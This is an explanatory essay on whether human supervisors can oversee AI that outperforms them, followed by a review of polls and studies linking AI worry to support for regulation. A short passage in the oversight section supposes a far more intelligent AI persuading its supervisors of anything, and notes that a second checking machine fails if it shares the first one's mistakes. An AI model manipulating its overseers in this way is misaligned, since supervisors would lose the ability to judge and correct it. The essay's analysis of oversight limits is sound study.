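Many rules require a person to supervise the machine. Under the AI Act, the supervisors of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, ignore its advice and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much.

Suppose a program and a doctor examine the same 1,000 X-rays for broken bones. The program gets 20 wrong and the doctor gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both misread roughly 2 of the X-rays.

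| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 882 | 98 |
| **Program wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 116 X-rays, of which the program is right about 98 and wrong about 18. If the doctor always overrules the program, there will be 100 mistakes. If the doctor always defers to it, there will be 20, the same as without supervision. The doctor can reduce the number of mistakes only by overruling the program more times when it is wrong than when it is right.

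This problem arises whenever a machine becomes much better than its supervisor at one job, even if it isn't superintelligent. Supervision can therefore stop working in one field after another, as it already has in chess, while people are still better at many things.

Some fields have ways around the problem. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with mathematical proofs in Lean. A supervisor can also look at the results. For example, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory can look in the warehouse now and then without understanding how the machines work or being able to make bottles.

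But the owner has months to look in the warehouse, and a person who supervises a fast machine may have no time. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. A supervisor with an off switch is in a similar position if nothing indicates when to press it.

For machines that we can't interrupt in time, Wiener advised making sure beforehand "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is good advice, but it's very hard to follow because people can be wrong about what they desire, as the factory owner was when he thought he desired maximum productivity.

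A machine much more intelligent than its supervisors would create a further difficulty, because they would often have to rely on its explanation of what it was doing. AI systems have already been more persuasive than champion debaters, and supervisors would be a poor safeguard if the machine could persuade them of anything. They could have a second machine check the first, but that wouldn't help if both made the same mistakes.

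The belief that machines will surpass us affects which rules we need and how soon. Requiring a person to approve every decision may be enough for a machine that is worse than that person. For a machine that is much better, we would also want tests before use, limits on what it can do, and independent checks on the results.

### Americans who want standards without fearing extinction

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25 per cent were not. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

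At least 11 per cent of respondents wanted standards without being concerned about survival. Even if everyone who was concerned supported the standards, along with the 2 per cent who gave no opinion about survival, they would make up only 75 of the 86 per cent in favour. The other 11 points must come from the 25 per cent who weren't concerned. So at least 44 per cent of the unconcerned supported the standards, and the true figure could be much higher.

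These people may have had concerns other than extinction. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is reason enough to want someone independent to check their products.

The poll also found that 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The question about standards is better than the one about guardrails because it includes a downside, without which a proposal is very easy to agree with.

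A question about human survival measures worry, which is different from a belief in machine superiority. Someone might fear that a dictator will use fairly stupid AI to start a nuclear war. And YouGov's polling showed that many Americans who expect AI to become more intelligent than people aren't concerned that it will end the human race.

### What fear changes in Germany

Cremaschi and his colleagues looked more closely at how worry is connected to support for rules. They used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, in which about 90 per cent said there should be legal requirements for AI.

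The researchers analysed the survey with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the answers to different questions. The network gives the probability of each answer for every combination of the answers with arrows pointing to it. The researchers can use it to estimate, for example, how likely someone who fears AI is to consider the rules too weak. An algorithm chose the arrows that best fitted the data, although the researchers ruled out some that made no sense, such as an arrow from a person's opinion of AI to their age.

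In the network, one arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to people's opinion of the EU's proposed rules, and another runs from that opinion to support for legal requirements. The table shows how the answers changed with the level of fear. The last column combines the researchers' probabilities for the two steps, so it only estimates how fear affects support through people's opinion of the rules.

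| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | EU rules not strict enough | EU rules too strict | Legal requirements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 20% | about 88% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 14% | about 89% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 11% | about 90% |
| Strongly agree | 48% | 9% | about 91% |

Fear greatly affected how strict people wanted the rules to be, but hardly affected whether they wanted rules. Even among people who considered the EU's rules too strict, about 73 per cent wanted some legal requirements.

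Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear explains 87.7 per cent of the variance in opinions of the EU's rules but only 0.4 per cent of the variance in support for legal requirements. These figures seem to describe variation in the network's predictions rather than in people's individual answers, because 35 per cent of the most fearful people still called the EU's rules appropriate. The first figure therefore makes the connection look stronger than it is.

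There are other reasons for caution. When nine people in ten already support something, no belief can make much difference to the level of support. A survey taken on three days also can't prove whether people think the rules are weak because they fear AI, or the reverse. Only about 23 per cent of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, so many probably had no settled opinion.

The survey had no question about whether AI would surpass human intelligence. The closest was whether AI would produce work that nobody could distinguish from a human's, and the answers explained almost none of the variation in support for legal requirements. Because matching a human's writing is very different from surpassing human intelligence, this is weak evidence that belief in machine ability doesn't determine whether people want rules.

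### Seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In every country, people on average agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a risk agreed more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, and people who knew more about AI agreed more strongly than those who knew less.

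The researchers also gave people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and asked which they preferred. Each proposal had a randomly chosen purpose (protecting people or promoting innovation), rule-maker (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). This design can measure how much each feature matters, because any other difference between the proposals should average out.

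People chose proposals to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. The preference was stronger among those who considered AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. It was weakest in India and China, and in China it was small enough to be due to chance.

These results fit the German ones fairly well, since more worried people want more protective rules but less worried people usually want rules too. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI was "an opportunity or a risk to human society", so they also measured worry rather than belief in superiority. Their experiment doesn't prove that worry causes the preference for safety, because they could randomize the proposals but not how worried people were.

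### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Gebru, Bender and others object that warnings about superintelligence distract from the harms AI is already doing. If they are right, a stronger belief in machine superiority could reduce support for ordinary rules.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In three experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about catastrophic dangers from AI, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were also more worried about immediate harms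 than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that an ordinary reader can worry about both. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a parliament has limited time, and a regulator that hires ten experts on superintelligence may not be able to afford ten more on software used in hiring. The headlines were also about danger, not intelligence, so the experiments don't show what happens when people become convinced only that machines will surpass us.

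Experts also disagree about AI. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they tended to fall into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

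Field's result might mean that learning the arguments makes experts more concerned, or equally that experts who are already concerned read more about the subject. The division he found is also about control. LeCun expects machines to surpass us and believes we can control them, so he would belong with those who see AI as a tool, many of whom don't think machines will surpass us.

To separate the effect of worry from that of belief in machine superiority, researchers would have to ask the same people whether machines will surpass us, whether they are worried, and which rules they want. They could then compare people who expect superintelligence but aren't worried with people who are worried but don't expect it. If the worried group wanted much stricter rules, worry would predict what people want governments to do better than belief in superiority would.
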